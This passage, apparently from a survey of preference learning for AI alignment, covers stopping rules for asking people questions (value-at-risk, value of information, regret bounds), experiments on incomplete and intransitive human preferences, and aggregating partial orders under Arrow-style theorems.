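Here V is the expected total reward of a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. If the best policy would earn 100, random actions 20 and the robot's policy 84, the nEVD is (100 − 84)/(100 − 20), or 0.2. Dividing by the gap between the best and random policies is necessary because reward units are arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply the raw loss by ten but leave the nEVD unchanged.

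After each demonstration, the robot decides whether to stop as follows:

1. Update the probabilities of the reward functions and draw a large sample of them.
2. Find the most probable reward function and the best policy for it.
3. Calculate that policy's nEVD under every reward function in the sample.
4. Find the value that a share α of these losses do not exceed. This is the α-value-at-risk.
5. Stop if the value-at-risk is at most a chosen threshold ε. Otherwise ask for another demonstration.

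With α = 0.95 and ε = 0.3, the robot stops when it is 95% confident that its loss is at most 30% of the gap between random and ideal behaviour. Minimax regret would instead use the largest loss under any reward function that could be true, however improbable.

A value-at-risk estimated from a finite sample could be too low, so the robot uses a slightly higher figure that is 95% likely to be above the true one. With 100 independent samples and α = 0.95, that figure is the second-largest loss instead of the sixth-largest.

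### How well the demonstration test works

Trinh and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments: a grid, a driving task, a lunar lander, and a task where the robot must avoid lava. They compared it with two simpler stopping rules. One stops when new demonstrations no longer change the robot's policy, and the other stops when the policy reproduces a set of demonstrations set aside for testing.

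The researchers scored each method's stopping decisions with F1, which is 1 if the robot never stops too early or too late. In the grid and driving tasks, their method scored close to 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the set-aside rule. Waiting for the policy to stop changing took slightly fewer demonstrations in these two tasks but was much less accurate. A policy can stay the same simply because the latest demonstrations repeat what earlier ones showed.

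Older methods gave similar guarantees but needed too many demonstrations to be practical. The researchers calculated that an older method would need about 1.6 million demonstrations to guarantee an nEVD of 0.1 in the grid task, and about 65,000 to guarantee 0.5. In a small grid, the new method's bound was close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

The method also tolerated some bad demonstrations. Accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of them were suboptimal, and the rate at which the robot wrongly declared that it had seen enough stayed below 5% until about 20% were. When the robot chose the states for demonstrations, it needed about 13% fewer of them.

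Eleven people then taught the robot themselves, with α = 0.95 and ε = 0.3, and rated the results out of 5 without knowing which stopping rule was in use:

| Stopping rule | Grid: states demonstrated | Grid: rating | Driving: states demonstrated | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Policy stops changing | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Set-aside demonstrations | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

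The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. The robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than in the simulations, probably because people chose informative examples while the simulations picked states at random. On average, 14% of people's demonstrations in the grid task and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal.

A proof in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) uses a situation so rare that it may never appear in the demonstrations. If it comes up 1% of the time, 100 random demonstrations have a 37% chance of missing it, and the robot then has to guess what the person would want there. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that asks people to compare two courses of action, chosen so that the answer reveals as much as possible about the unknown weights. The paper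 also drops the assumption that people attend to everything that affects the reward, and lets β change from question to question depending on which features the robot expects the person to notice.

### When a question is worth its cost

A fixed confidence level or regret threshold takes no account of what the next question costs or whether the answer would change anything. The value of information, a measure that decision theorists developed in the 1960s, does both. Let b be the system's beliefs about what the person wants, and let V(b) be the expected utility of the option that looks best under those beliefs. A question q with possible answers y is worth

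VoI(q) = Σ P(y) · V(b after answer y) − V(b).

Let c be the penalty for asking a question. The system asks the question with the highest value if that value is more than c. Otherwise it stops and acts.

Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that a user wants a general answer to a sensitive question rather than a full one. The right choice earns 10 points and the wrong one earns none, so acting now earns 7 on average. Asking the user which they want would raise the average to 10 if their reply were always right, a gain of 3. If the reply is right only 73% of the time, asking raises the average to 7.3, a gain of 0.3. If asking subtracts 0.5 points, the assistant should ask when the reply is reliable but not when it is this noisy.

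If the assistant starts out 80% sure, the noisy question is worth nothing, because a general answer would still look better even if the user asked for a full one. More generally, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that an answer has no positive value unless it changes the system's beliefs, what it may do, or the value of its options.

But two noisy answers can be valuable even when one is not. If the user asks for a full answer both times, the assistant should change its decision. The pair of questions is worth 0.49 points, so asking both would be worthwhile at a penalty of 0.2 points each. A system that looks only one question ahead would stop without asking either.

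Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied a one-step rule of this kind to language models in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The model estimates the probabilities itself and simulates the possible answers. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, with a lead of up to 1.36 utility points when the penalty for each question was high. The alternatives included stopping at a fixed confidence level, which had to be retuned for each task and penalty. The one-step rule adjusts automatically when more is at stake. In these tests, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess.

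An assistant can also learn what a person wants by acting, if the person can correct the result. The method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the value of such corrections. In a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. In a separate question-answering task where users could easily correct answers, the method often estimated that asking first had no advantage, but this result wouldn't carry over to actions that are hard to undo. A language model played the users in these experiments.

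How much a question burdens someone can also depend on what else they are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, so a question about one task leaves less attention for the others.

### Random errors and systematic distortion

More comparisons reduce the effect of random errors at a predictable rate. Agnihotri and colleagues consider a system that starts with a set of past comparisons, runs a fixed number of further trials, and then chooses one policy. In each trial, it draws two plausible versions of the reward function and the environment, finds the best policy for each, tries both policies, and asks a rater which result is better. The loss is the final policy's expected shortfall from the best one, so trying a poor policy during the trials does not add to it.

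For a given set of past comparisons, their upper limit on this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of trials, so halving it takes about four times as many trials. The limit approaches zero as the number of past comparisons grows and the rater's skill approaches an expert's. The limit helps a designer plan how many comparisons to collect, but it assumes that the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model and that the designer knows or can estimate how reliable the rater is.

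Systematic distortion, unlike random noise, may not average out. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a system that gets feedback from M sources in each of K rounds. Each source's probability of preferring one result to another can differ from the ideal by a total of at most ω over all the rounds. They prove that, for any method, the total loss can be at least on the order of √(K/M) or ω, whichever is larger. Adding sources reduces √(K/M) but not ω.

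The proof for ω uses feedback that doesn't reveal which of two actions is better. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and ω is 500. An ideal rater would prefer the better action to a reference action 55% of the time, and the worse one 50% of the time. But every source prefers each action to the reference 50% of the time. This distortion is at most 0.05 per round, so the total stays within 500. Because the answers are equally likely whichever action is better, the system can do no better than guess. On average, it picks the worse action in half the rounds and loses 0.05 each time, for a total of 250. If the distortion continues at the same rate, asking more questions doesn't reduce the average loss per round.

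Treating distorted answers as merely noisy can increase the loss. Shi and colleagues give a case in which it grows in proportion to ω√K instead of ω. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to rounds where its estimates are uncertain. When the system knows how its actions affect the environment, the algorithm's total loss is at most on the order of √(K/M) + ω. But this guarantee requires an upper limit on ω, and it may not be possible to infer one from the answers. In the coin-flip example, the distorted answers are indistinguishable from those of people who are indifferent between the two actions.

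### When several reward functions fit the answers

Even accurate answers can fit more than one reward function. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use the term "feasible set" for all the reward functions that fit, and say the true reward is only partially identifiable.

This is often harmless. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding 5 to every option's reward fits the comparisons equally well and leads to the same choice. But suppose the longer answer was also the more accurate one in every pair people compared. A reward for length and a reward for accuracy would then fit the data equally well. They recommend the same choice whenever the longest answer is the most accurate, but may differ when a short answer is better. No number of further comparisons of the same kind would distinguish the two rewards, but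 a single comparison between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one might.

A probability can hide this problem. If the system starts with a 96% probability that people want length and a 4% probability that they want accuracy, comparisons that fit both equally well won't change those probabilities. A 95% value-at-risk can then leave out the accuracy reward, so the system may stop with a policy that would do badly under it. Lazzati and Metelli instead recommend choosing the policy that performs best under the worst reward function in the feasible set. This choice doesn't depend on the starting probabilities.

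The feasible set plays the same role as the completions earlier. If one option is best under every reward function in the set, the system doesn't need to find out which function is true. The scale of the rewards usually doesn't matter either, because doubling them all leaves the best option unchanged. But scale does matter for the value of information, because doubling the rewards makes every question look twice as valuable relative to the penalty for asking it.

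### What each guarantee depends on

| Reason to stop | What it guarantees | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary winner | The option wins in every completion | Correct answers and a complete ranking for each person |
| Share of completions | The option wins in a given share of completions | The same, plus a realistic distribution if the share is to be a probability |
| Demonstration sufficiency | The loss is below a threshold with a given probability | The right features, a realistic model of mistakes, and reasonable starting probabilities |
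| Value of information | No single further question is expected to repay its cost | Accurate beliefs, and utilities and costs on the same scale |
| Best-policy bound | The final policy's loss shrinks as trials accumulate | Bradley–Terry answers and a rater of known reliability |
| Bound for distorted feedback | The total loss grows at most in line with √(K/M) + ω | A correct upper limit on the distortion |

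Unlike the necessary-winner test, methods that model mistakes can tolerate wrong answers if their model of mistakes is good. If that model is wrong, the system may report 95% confidence when the true probability is much lower, and the calculation will not reveal the error. Most of these methods also assume that a single reward function underlies all the answers. When the answers come from a group, fitting a single reward function is itself a way of aggregating preferences, and it has its own flaws.

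A system can combine the two approaches by first finding a necessary winner, then checking which answers the result depends on and asking those questions again, as with person 5's comparison of A and B. This takes far fewer questions than repeating all of them, and it needs only a rough estimate of how often people make mistakes. If the decision is hard to reverse, the system should probably also ask someone else or reword the question, since the same person may repeat the same mistake.

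If a person picks between A and B at random because she cannot compare them, the Bradley–Terry model represents her as valuing them equally. Asking more questions only increases the system's confidence that she is indifferent.

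## Whether human preferences form partial orders

The stopping test assumes that each person's preferences are transitive and stay the same until the system acts. The system also has to distinguish real gaps in a person's ranking from comparisons it hasn't asked about. These assumptions are weaker than those behind a utility function, which leaves no gaps. Economists and psychologists have tested them, mostly with small gambles for money, and philosophers have argued over what a gap is.

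### The small-improvement argument

Suppose Jonas cannot choose between apartment A, which is near his work, and apartment C, which has a garden. He may be indifferent between them. Now suppose the landlord of A takes €10 a month off the rent. Jonas prefers the cheaper A to the original one, so if he had been indifferent between A and C, he would now choose A. If he still can't choose, he was not indifferent, and he preferred neither.

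Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. In the 1980s Joseph Raz treated this resistance to small improvements as the mark of incommensurable options. Ruth Chang later argued that we can still compare such options. In her view, neither is better and they are not equally good, but they are "on a par". Raz and Chang were writing about which option is better, but the argument has the same form for preferences. A partial order can't distinguish parity from incomparability, since it leaves the pair unranked in both cases.

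Gaps like this arise easily when someone has more than one way of valuing the options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Suppose someone puts the chance of a verb at one in three. The second gamble pays more on average, $10.00 against $9.67. But if she is cautious enough to have logarithmic utility, she values the first as much as a guaranteed $9.62 and the second only as much as a guaranteed $7.32. If both attitudes to risk seem reasonable to her, she cannot rank the gambles. She still cannot rank them if both prizes of the first gamble rise by ten cents, because it still pays less on average.

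Robert Aumann proposed a model of this kind in 1962. A person has a set of utility functions and prefers one option to another only when every function ranks it higher. Her preferences are then transitive, because if every function ranks A above B and B above C, every function also ranks A above C. A partial order therefore describes the preferences of someone torn between several consistent points of view.

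Jonas might also fail the €10 test because he doesn't notice small differences. Benavoli and colleagues model a person with a single utility function who can tell two options apart only if their utilities differ by more than a threshold. A discount worth more than twice the threshold would always settle his choice. His strict preferences are still transitive, so they still form a partial order. If A and C are too close for him to tell apart, the system loses little by picking either, but if he can't choose because the garden and the short commute both matter a great deal to him, the wrong pick could be a serious loss by one of his own standards.

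### Vagueness as a rival explanation

John Broome explains the same cases without incomparability. Suppose A's rent starts so high that Jonas clearly prefers C, and falls by a euro at a time until he clearly prefers A. He can't choose at some rents in between. According to Raz and Chang, it is false at those rents that A is better and false that C is better. According to Broome, neither claim is true or false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man of 1.78 metres is tall.

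His argument, from a 1997 essay, concerns the edges of the range. Suppose the edges are blurred. Then at some rents near the cheap end, it is false that C is better, but neither true nor false that A is better. Broome holds that if it is false that C is better than A, and not false that A is better than C, then A is better. But then it is true that A is better at those rents, which contradicts the assumption that the edge is blurred. A range of incomparability would therefore need sharp edges, so a single euro could take Jonas from incomparability to a clear preference. Broome finds this hard to believe and concludes that the whole range is vague.

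Critics reject the principle he relies on. Chang also points out that people are content to settle borderline cases arbitrarily, for instance by stipulating that 1.78 metres counts as tall, but a stipulation would not settle a hard choice between two careers.

The dispute affects what a completion means. If Broome is right, each completion is one way of making a vague preference precise, and an option that wins in every completion wins however we make the preference precise. The stopping test then makes sense for real gaps as well as for unasked comparisons. If Raz or Chang is right, filling a real gap means inventing a preference the person doesn't have. The two views agree on when an option is certain to be one person's favourite, because she must already rank it above all the others. They can disagree when a rule combines her preferences with other people's.

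### Experiments that let people leave a pair unranked

An experiment that makes people choose cannot directly show that they are unable to rank two options, so researchers have given them other ways to respond. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people postpone a choice between lotteries at a small cost. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay for a delay. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete. But a person with complete preferences might also pay for a delay if she thinks her tastes may change before she has to choose.

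Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of their participants made choices that conflict with having complete preferences that satisfy Certainty Independence. Under this condition, mixing two options with the same sure prize, in the same proportion, does not change which one a person prefers. The choices could come from complete preferences that violate the condition, so this result alone does not show that half the participants had incomplete preferences. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites the result as a conflict with standard models of rational preference without mentioning the condition.

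In a second experiment, about half the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* rules out choice mistakes, distorted probabilities and an inability to notice small differences as causes of this behavior.

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) identify three reasons people may prefer to leave a choice to chance: they are indifferent, they want to hedge, or they cannot rank the options. Only the last implies a gap in their preferences, so the researchers count a choice as evidence of a gap only if, under broad assumptions, no one with complete preferences could make it. They often found such choices.

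Nielsen and Rigotti asked people more directly. In their main sample, 639 people recruited online compared 25 gambles with each of two fixed ones. For each pair, they could rank one gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from the rankings, used the estimate to predict what the person would pick in a choice they never saw, and based any bonus on that prediction. "Don't know" answers didn't enter the estimate, so people had a reason to rank a pair only if they trusted their answer.

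| Participants | Share with at least one "don't know" |
|---|---|
| Whole main sample | 39% |
| Those sure of their estimate of how likely a verb was | 36% |
| Those unsure of it | 43% |
| A separate treatment with more complex and ambiguous options | 76% |

Many people reported gaps, but each on only a few questions. About 3% of all answers were "don't know", and people who gave that answer at least once gave it in about 7% of comparisons. When the researchers told another group the exact odds, about as many people reported gaps. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from people's attitudes to risk, which more information about the gambles would not resolve.

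People were slowest when they answered "don't know", so they were probably not using it to save effort. They also tended to use it for gambles that differed a lot, which suggests conflicting considerations rather than differences too small to notice. However, 75% of those who used the answer said afterwards that they didn't know which gamble they preferred, which fits a person who has a preference but hasn't found it yet. Only 17% said they didn't know how to compare the gambles. The 39% figure therefore estimates how many people reported some gap in their preferences, and the share who found two gambles incomparable may be much smaller.

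Indifference is easier to separate, because people can say that several options would all do. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) let people select more than one item from each menu, in one treatment that required a choice and another that left them freer. According to the paper's 2021 version, the experimenter then drew one menu at random, reminded the person what she had selected from it, and let her choose again. She lost part of her payment if she now picked something outside her earlier selection. If she had selected the whole menu, she received an item at random, which would not bother someone who was indifferent.

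Allowing for gaps in preferences can also make people's behaviour easier to explain. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) describes participants who departed from the standard model because they sometimes put off choosing, though the choices they did make could be consistent. For most of them, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted better than one with complete preferences. In that model, a person chooses an option if she prefers it to everything else on the menu, and otherwise puts off choosing.

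### Whether people's preferences are transitive

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles to produce cycles in people's preferences. From the first gamble to the last, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. A person might therefore choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but the likelier win when comparing the first gamble with the last, where the difference in chances was obvious. Her choices would then form a cycle. Tversky chose eight students out of eighteen because they had shown a tendency towards this pattern, and gave them each pair twenty times. Several of them produced cycles, but because he had selected them for this tendency, their results can't be used to estimate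 how common cycles are.

In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies. They objected to the usual standard of evidence for intransitive preferences, that a person chose A over B most of the time, B over C most of the time, and C over A most of the time. Suppose Ines's ranking varies from day to day among three orders, each equally common: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. She then chooses A over B on two days in three, and B over C and C over A just as often. Her usual choices form a cycle even though her ranking is transitive every day.

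A better test follows from the fact that any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. If a person always has some transitive ranking, however often it changes, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2.

The rates of Ines's three choices add up to exactly 2, so they pass the test. If she made each choice 80% of the time, the sum would be 2.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings could produce it. Regenwetter and his co-authors used tests of this kind and found that the data from many of the studies were consistent with transitive preferences.

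Their result supports the partial-order model, but a system that asks each question only once can still receive a cycle. If Ines compares each pair on a different day, and her ranking on one day doesn't depend on the others, her answers have a one in three chance of forming a cycle. The cycle would come from her ranking changing between days, not from her preferences being intransitive on any one day. None of her answers would be a mistake, but the system would still have to decide which one to drop, as described earlier.

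### Whether preferences last as long as the questioning

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), reviewing earlier work, note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision again. Nielsen and Rigotti saw this within one session of about 35 minutes, in which participants went through all the gambles both with and without being required to choose. At least once, 95% of participants reported a clear preference when they didn't have to choose, but picked the other gamble when they did. Nielsen and Rigotti call these reversals indirect evidence of gaps in preferences, and 98% of participants either showed such a reversal or reported a gap directly.

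That percentage makes people look more inconsistent than they were. With 50 comparisons, if people slipped at random on 6% of their answers, about 95% of them would reverse themselves at least once. The reversals were concentrated in the questions where other people most often answered "don't know", which is a better reason to suspect gaps in their preferences. But hard questions could produce both more gaps and more slips.

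Answers to moral questions may be less stable. *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, a 2024 study by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On average, people changed their answers to the controversial cases around 10–18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. This matters most when a result depends on a few answers. If a necessary winner depends on five answers, and each has a 10% chance of changing on another day, there is a 41% chance that at least one would change. If each has an 18% chance, the figure rises to 63%.

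Some of this variation may be noise around a settled view, which repeated questions can average out. People may also construct their preferences when asked, so that their answers depend on how the question is put. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) gives an example from research by Tversky and others, in which 48% of 104 people selected one option in a direct choice, but only 12% of 170 people favoured it in a matching task. In a matching task, people fill in a missing figure that would make two options equally good, and the researcher infers from it which option they prefer. Repeating either question would make its answer look more certain without reducing the disagreement between the two.

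A system can respond by asking in both formats and recording only the comparisons on which they agree. If each format gives a transitive ranking, the comparisons they share are also transitive, so the result is a partial order. Suppose one format gives A, B, C and the other gives B, A, C. Both place C last, so the system records that and leaves A and B unranked relative to each other. This record contains fewer comparisons, but they don't depend on which of the two formats the designer chose. The system should also record that it has already asked about A and B, because asking again in the first format would only repeat the first answer.

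### How a forced choice makes a consistent person look irrational

Forced choices can make a person with real gaps in her preferences reverse her choices, and Benavoli and colleagues model how this happens. In their model, she has two utility functions and applies each consistently. When they disagree and she must choose anyway, she combines them with a weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second. Because she does this in her head, the weight varies a little each time.

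Suppose that w averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Option X is 5 points better than Y by her first utility function and 4 points worse by her second. She picks X when 5w > 4(1 − w), or w > 4/9, which happens about 71% of the time. Now compare two other options, one of which is better by 0.6 points on the first function and 0.4 on the second. With equal weights, the better option leads by 0.5 points in both pairs. But the two functions agree on the second pair, so she picks the better option every time.

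In general, her choices look like those of someone with one utility function whose judgement is noisy. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the standard deviation of the apparent noise is approximately

τ · |(ν₁(X) − ν₁(Y)) − (ν₂(X) − ν₂(Y))|,

where ν₁ and ν₂ are the two functions and τ is the standard deviation of the weight. For a given size of the two differences, the noise is largest when they point in opposite directions. A system that expects the same amount of noise everywhere will misread the pattern. It may treat the 71% as a weak preference for X and the 100% as a strong one, although the person's averaged utilities differ by the same amount in both.

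The result depends on how she resolves the conflict. If she always used the same weight, her forced choices would be consistent and would hide the gap completely. Benavoli and colleagues say that other random mechanisms also make a rational person look irrational. They call current alignment practice flawed from the start because it collects forced choices. They also prove that if a rational person can report that two options are incomparable, deferring to her is never a dominated choice for the machine.

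Forced choices can create cycles. Suppose Ines judges three apartments by rent, size and location. By rent she ranks them A, B, C, by size B, C, A, and by location C, A, B. If she has to choose between two apartments, she might pick the one that is better on two of the three criteria, which gives her A over B, B over C and C over A. If she could decline to choose whenever the criteria disagree, she would leave all three pairs unranked, and her recorded preferences would contain no cycle.

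Nielsen and Rigotti's data partly fit this account. Violations of transitivity were far more common when people had to choose, but gaps and indifference could explain only about a third of them. Nielsen and Rigotti also draw a milder conclusion than Benavoli and colleagues. Because gaps were rare for the simple gambles they tested, they expect forced choices to approximate people's underlying tastes fairly well in similar experiments. They think the approximation would be worse for more complicated options.

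### What to offer people besides a choice

The evidence supports giving people separate answer options for "equally good", "I can't compare these" and "I don't know yet". Only the third means that more time or information might help. Nielsen and Rigotti combined the last two in a single "don't know" option, so it is hard to tell how many of their participants really couldn't compare the alternatives.

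People who can decline to choose at no cost may skip any comparison that takes effort, so the experiments attach a small cost to declining or give people a reason to answer well. A system could also use Jonas's discount as a follow-up question. When a person answers "equally good", the system can improve one option slightly and ask again. If the person still can't choose, "equally good" was probably the wrong answer. The improvement must be large enough to notice, and the follow-up doubles the number of questions for that pair, so the system should save it for comparisons that could change the result.

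Some datasets already contain such answers. In May 2026, Gerasimou publicly archived the data from his experiment, which separates indifference from indecision in each person's preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) let people answer "can't tell" when comparing two courses of action, but excluded those answers from their analysis. If people give that answer mostly when considerations conflict, excluding it makes their preferences look more complete than they are.

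### Changing people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch by influencing people to answer as the model assumes, rather than by looking for a model that describes people better. Participants who had learned the scoring compared short routes of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted a point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. People can judge a route by the points it collects or by its regret, meaning how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones. A route that picks up a coin but heads away from the goal may look good when judged by points but bad when judged by regret.

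The researchers tried three kinds of influence:

| Influence | People per condition | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the points or the regret of each route | 39–43 | Significant shift towards either standard |
| Teaching people to apply one standard | 10 | Significant for both in the same task, but only for points in a new task |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small but significant shift towards points, none towards regret |

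The researchers changed the wording only slightly, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the task with random events, a question meant to encourage a third standard significantly moved people towards regret instead. Each condition had so few people that the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the unintended shift shows how hard it is to predict the effect of rewording a question.

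Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. They could partly check this in their experiments, because they had taught everyone the correct scoring and could compare it with what the system learned. After people had learned to judge by points, their answers agreed more closely with the points-based model, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly.

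There is no independent record of people's values to check their answers against. If a developer trains raters to judge answers by a certain standard and the reward model then fits their choices better, the raters may have become clearer about what they want, or they may have started answering a different question. An interface can also hide a partial order. If it asks people to drag options into a list, it always produces a complete and transitive ranking, so the ranking is poor evidence that their preferences are complete and transitive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite findings that people override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system, to teach it the norms they think it should have. To find out how much an interface affects the result, a developer could give some participants a different wording and run the stopping test on each group separately.

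### Whether preferences are the right thing to learn

A more basic objection is that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a bare ranking loses those reasons. Someone may prefer one answer because it is honest and another because it is kind. A system that records only which answer they preferred doesn't learn what honesty or kindness means to them, so it may have no basis for choosing when the two conflict in a new case. Preferences also change with time and context, and a ranking doesn't show whether anyone ought to act on them.

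Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role. A general assistant would aim to meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Li agrees and gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may concentrate on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis, though both work from shared principles of medical ethics. Pooling the two groups' preferences could lose the difference between their roles.

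Part of this objection is compatible with the partial-order model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the assumptions that preferences are complete and that a single number can represent them, and they list partial orders among the alternatives. They also accept that learning a reward function can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against each other.

Standards still require finding out what people think. The people affected by a hospital's assistant may disagree about what a good assistant would do, and someone has to decide when their discussion has settled the matter. The options could then be rules for the assistant, and people could judge which rule is acceptable for the role rather than which one they would like. The stopping test works the same way on those judgements if they are transitive and stable. Li also points out that the quality of negotiated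 standards depends on whether a community has the means to take part, so the process could deepen existing inequalities.

But the objection limits what a necessary winner can justify. If people's preferences rest on false information, or have adapted to bad circumstances, an option can win in every completion and still be bad for them. More comparisons would not reveal the problem, because the test doesn't take into account the reasons for people's answers, but asking for those reasons could. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against confusing a judgement about one norm with a preference that takes everything into account. A person may judge one answer more honest but prefer another, and a system that stores both judgements as the same kind of comparison may create a conflict that the person never had.

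### Where partial orders are a fair approximation

The model works best for familiar options that people can compare on a few dimensions, over a short period. Simple gambles come closest to this in the experiments, and people reported gaps in only about one in thirty comparisons between them. Choosing a restaurant or a meeting date is probably similar, though none of these experiments tested it. Transitivity is a reasonable assumption for such choices unless someone has designed the options to bring out cycles, as Tversky did. People will still make occasional slips, which the methods for noisy answers can handle.

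For complex choices such as apartments or medical treatments, a partial order is still a fair description if the system lets people leave pairs unranked. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the options more complex and ambiguous, the share of people reporting a gap in their preferences rose from 39% to 76%. A linear order would describe these people's preferences poorly, and requiring one would cause some of the inconsistency in their answers.

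Contested moral questions fit the model least well. In the kidney study, people often changed their minds within two weeks, especially on difficult cases. A partial order can describe what someone thinks on a given day, but the system would have to ask again before acting on an old answer, and keep only the comparisons that the person repeats. Rules for how an AI model should behave combine most of these difficulties, because they are unfamiliar and involve several values at once, and people may form a view of them only when asked. None of these experiments tested preferences about such rules, so a developer would need to measure gaps and reversals in people's preferences in a pilot study before relying on the stopping test.

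## Combining preferences that contain real gaps

When a person can't compare two options, she has no hidden ranking of them, so any ranking a system fills in gives her an opinion she doesn't hold. A system that serves a group must therefore combine preferences without filling in these gaps.

The five people in the example are deciding whether an AI assistant should answer a sensitive request in full (A), answer in general terms (B) or refuse (C). At first, person 4 had said only that she prefers B to C, and person 5 only that he prefers A to C. Suppose they have no other preferences among these options. The stopping test then keeps both A and B as possible winners, and no honest answer can rule out either. B wins 67% of the completions, but that doesn't give it a 67% chance of being the right choice, because every completion adds preferences that persons 4 and 5 don't have.

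Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Aggregating Incomplete Pairwise Preferences by Weight*, propose rules for such groups that count only the comparisons people have made.

### Winners in a partial order

In the model by Pini and colleagues, a completion fills in only the pairs that the system hasn't asked about. Suppose person 4 ranks B above C but hasn't yet compared A with either. Her order could turn out in eight ways, because ties and incomparability are also possible answers. Once she says she can't compare A with B or C, only one order remains, with B above C and A unranked against both.

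The group's order can also contain gaps, and its winners are the options that have no other option ranked above them. Under the Pareto rule, a pair stays unranked if even one person disagrees with the others' preference or answers "I can't compare these".

Now suppose that person 5 has said he prefers B to A, so his ranking is B, A, C, and that person 4's two gaps are real:

| Pair | Preferences | Cannot compare | Pareto rule | Majority of those with a view |
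|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 for B, 1 for A | 1 | Unranked | B over A |
| A and C | 4 for A | 1 | Unranked | A over C |
| B and C | 5 for B | 0 | B over C | B over C |

The Pareto rule leaves A and B undominated. This holds for all eight of person 4's possible orders, because the other four people already disagree about A and B, and all five prefer B to C. The system therefore didn't need to ask her anything more to apply the rule, although two options remain. A majority vote among the four people with a view on A and B would choose B by 3 to 1.

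### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining complete rankings can meet a short list of reasonable requirements. The theorem applies when there are at least two people and three options, people may submit any rankings, and the rule must always return a complete ranking, possibly with ties. The requirements are:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
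- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- **No dictator:** there is nobody whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's.

The Borda rule has no dictator, but it violates independence, as person 5's false answer about C showed. Pairwise majority voting satisfies all three requirements but can produce a cycle, which is not a ranking.

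Gaps seem to offer a way out, since the group could leave a disputed pair unranked and contradict nobody. Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, worked out how much this helps. They distinguish three kinds of dictator:

| Kind | What the person controls |
|---|---|
| Strong dictator | The group's order is always identical to hers |
| Dictator | Whenever she prefers X to Y, so does the group |
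| Weak dictator | Whenever she prefers X to Y, the group either agrees or leaves the pair unranked |

A weak dictator has a veto over any ranking that contradicts her, and several people can have one at the same time.

One theorem applies when people may submit any partial orders and the group's order may also have gaps, as long as all the options at the top of the group's order are tied with one another or all those at the bottom are. With at least two people and three options, any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence then has at least one weak dictator.

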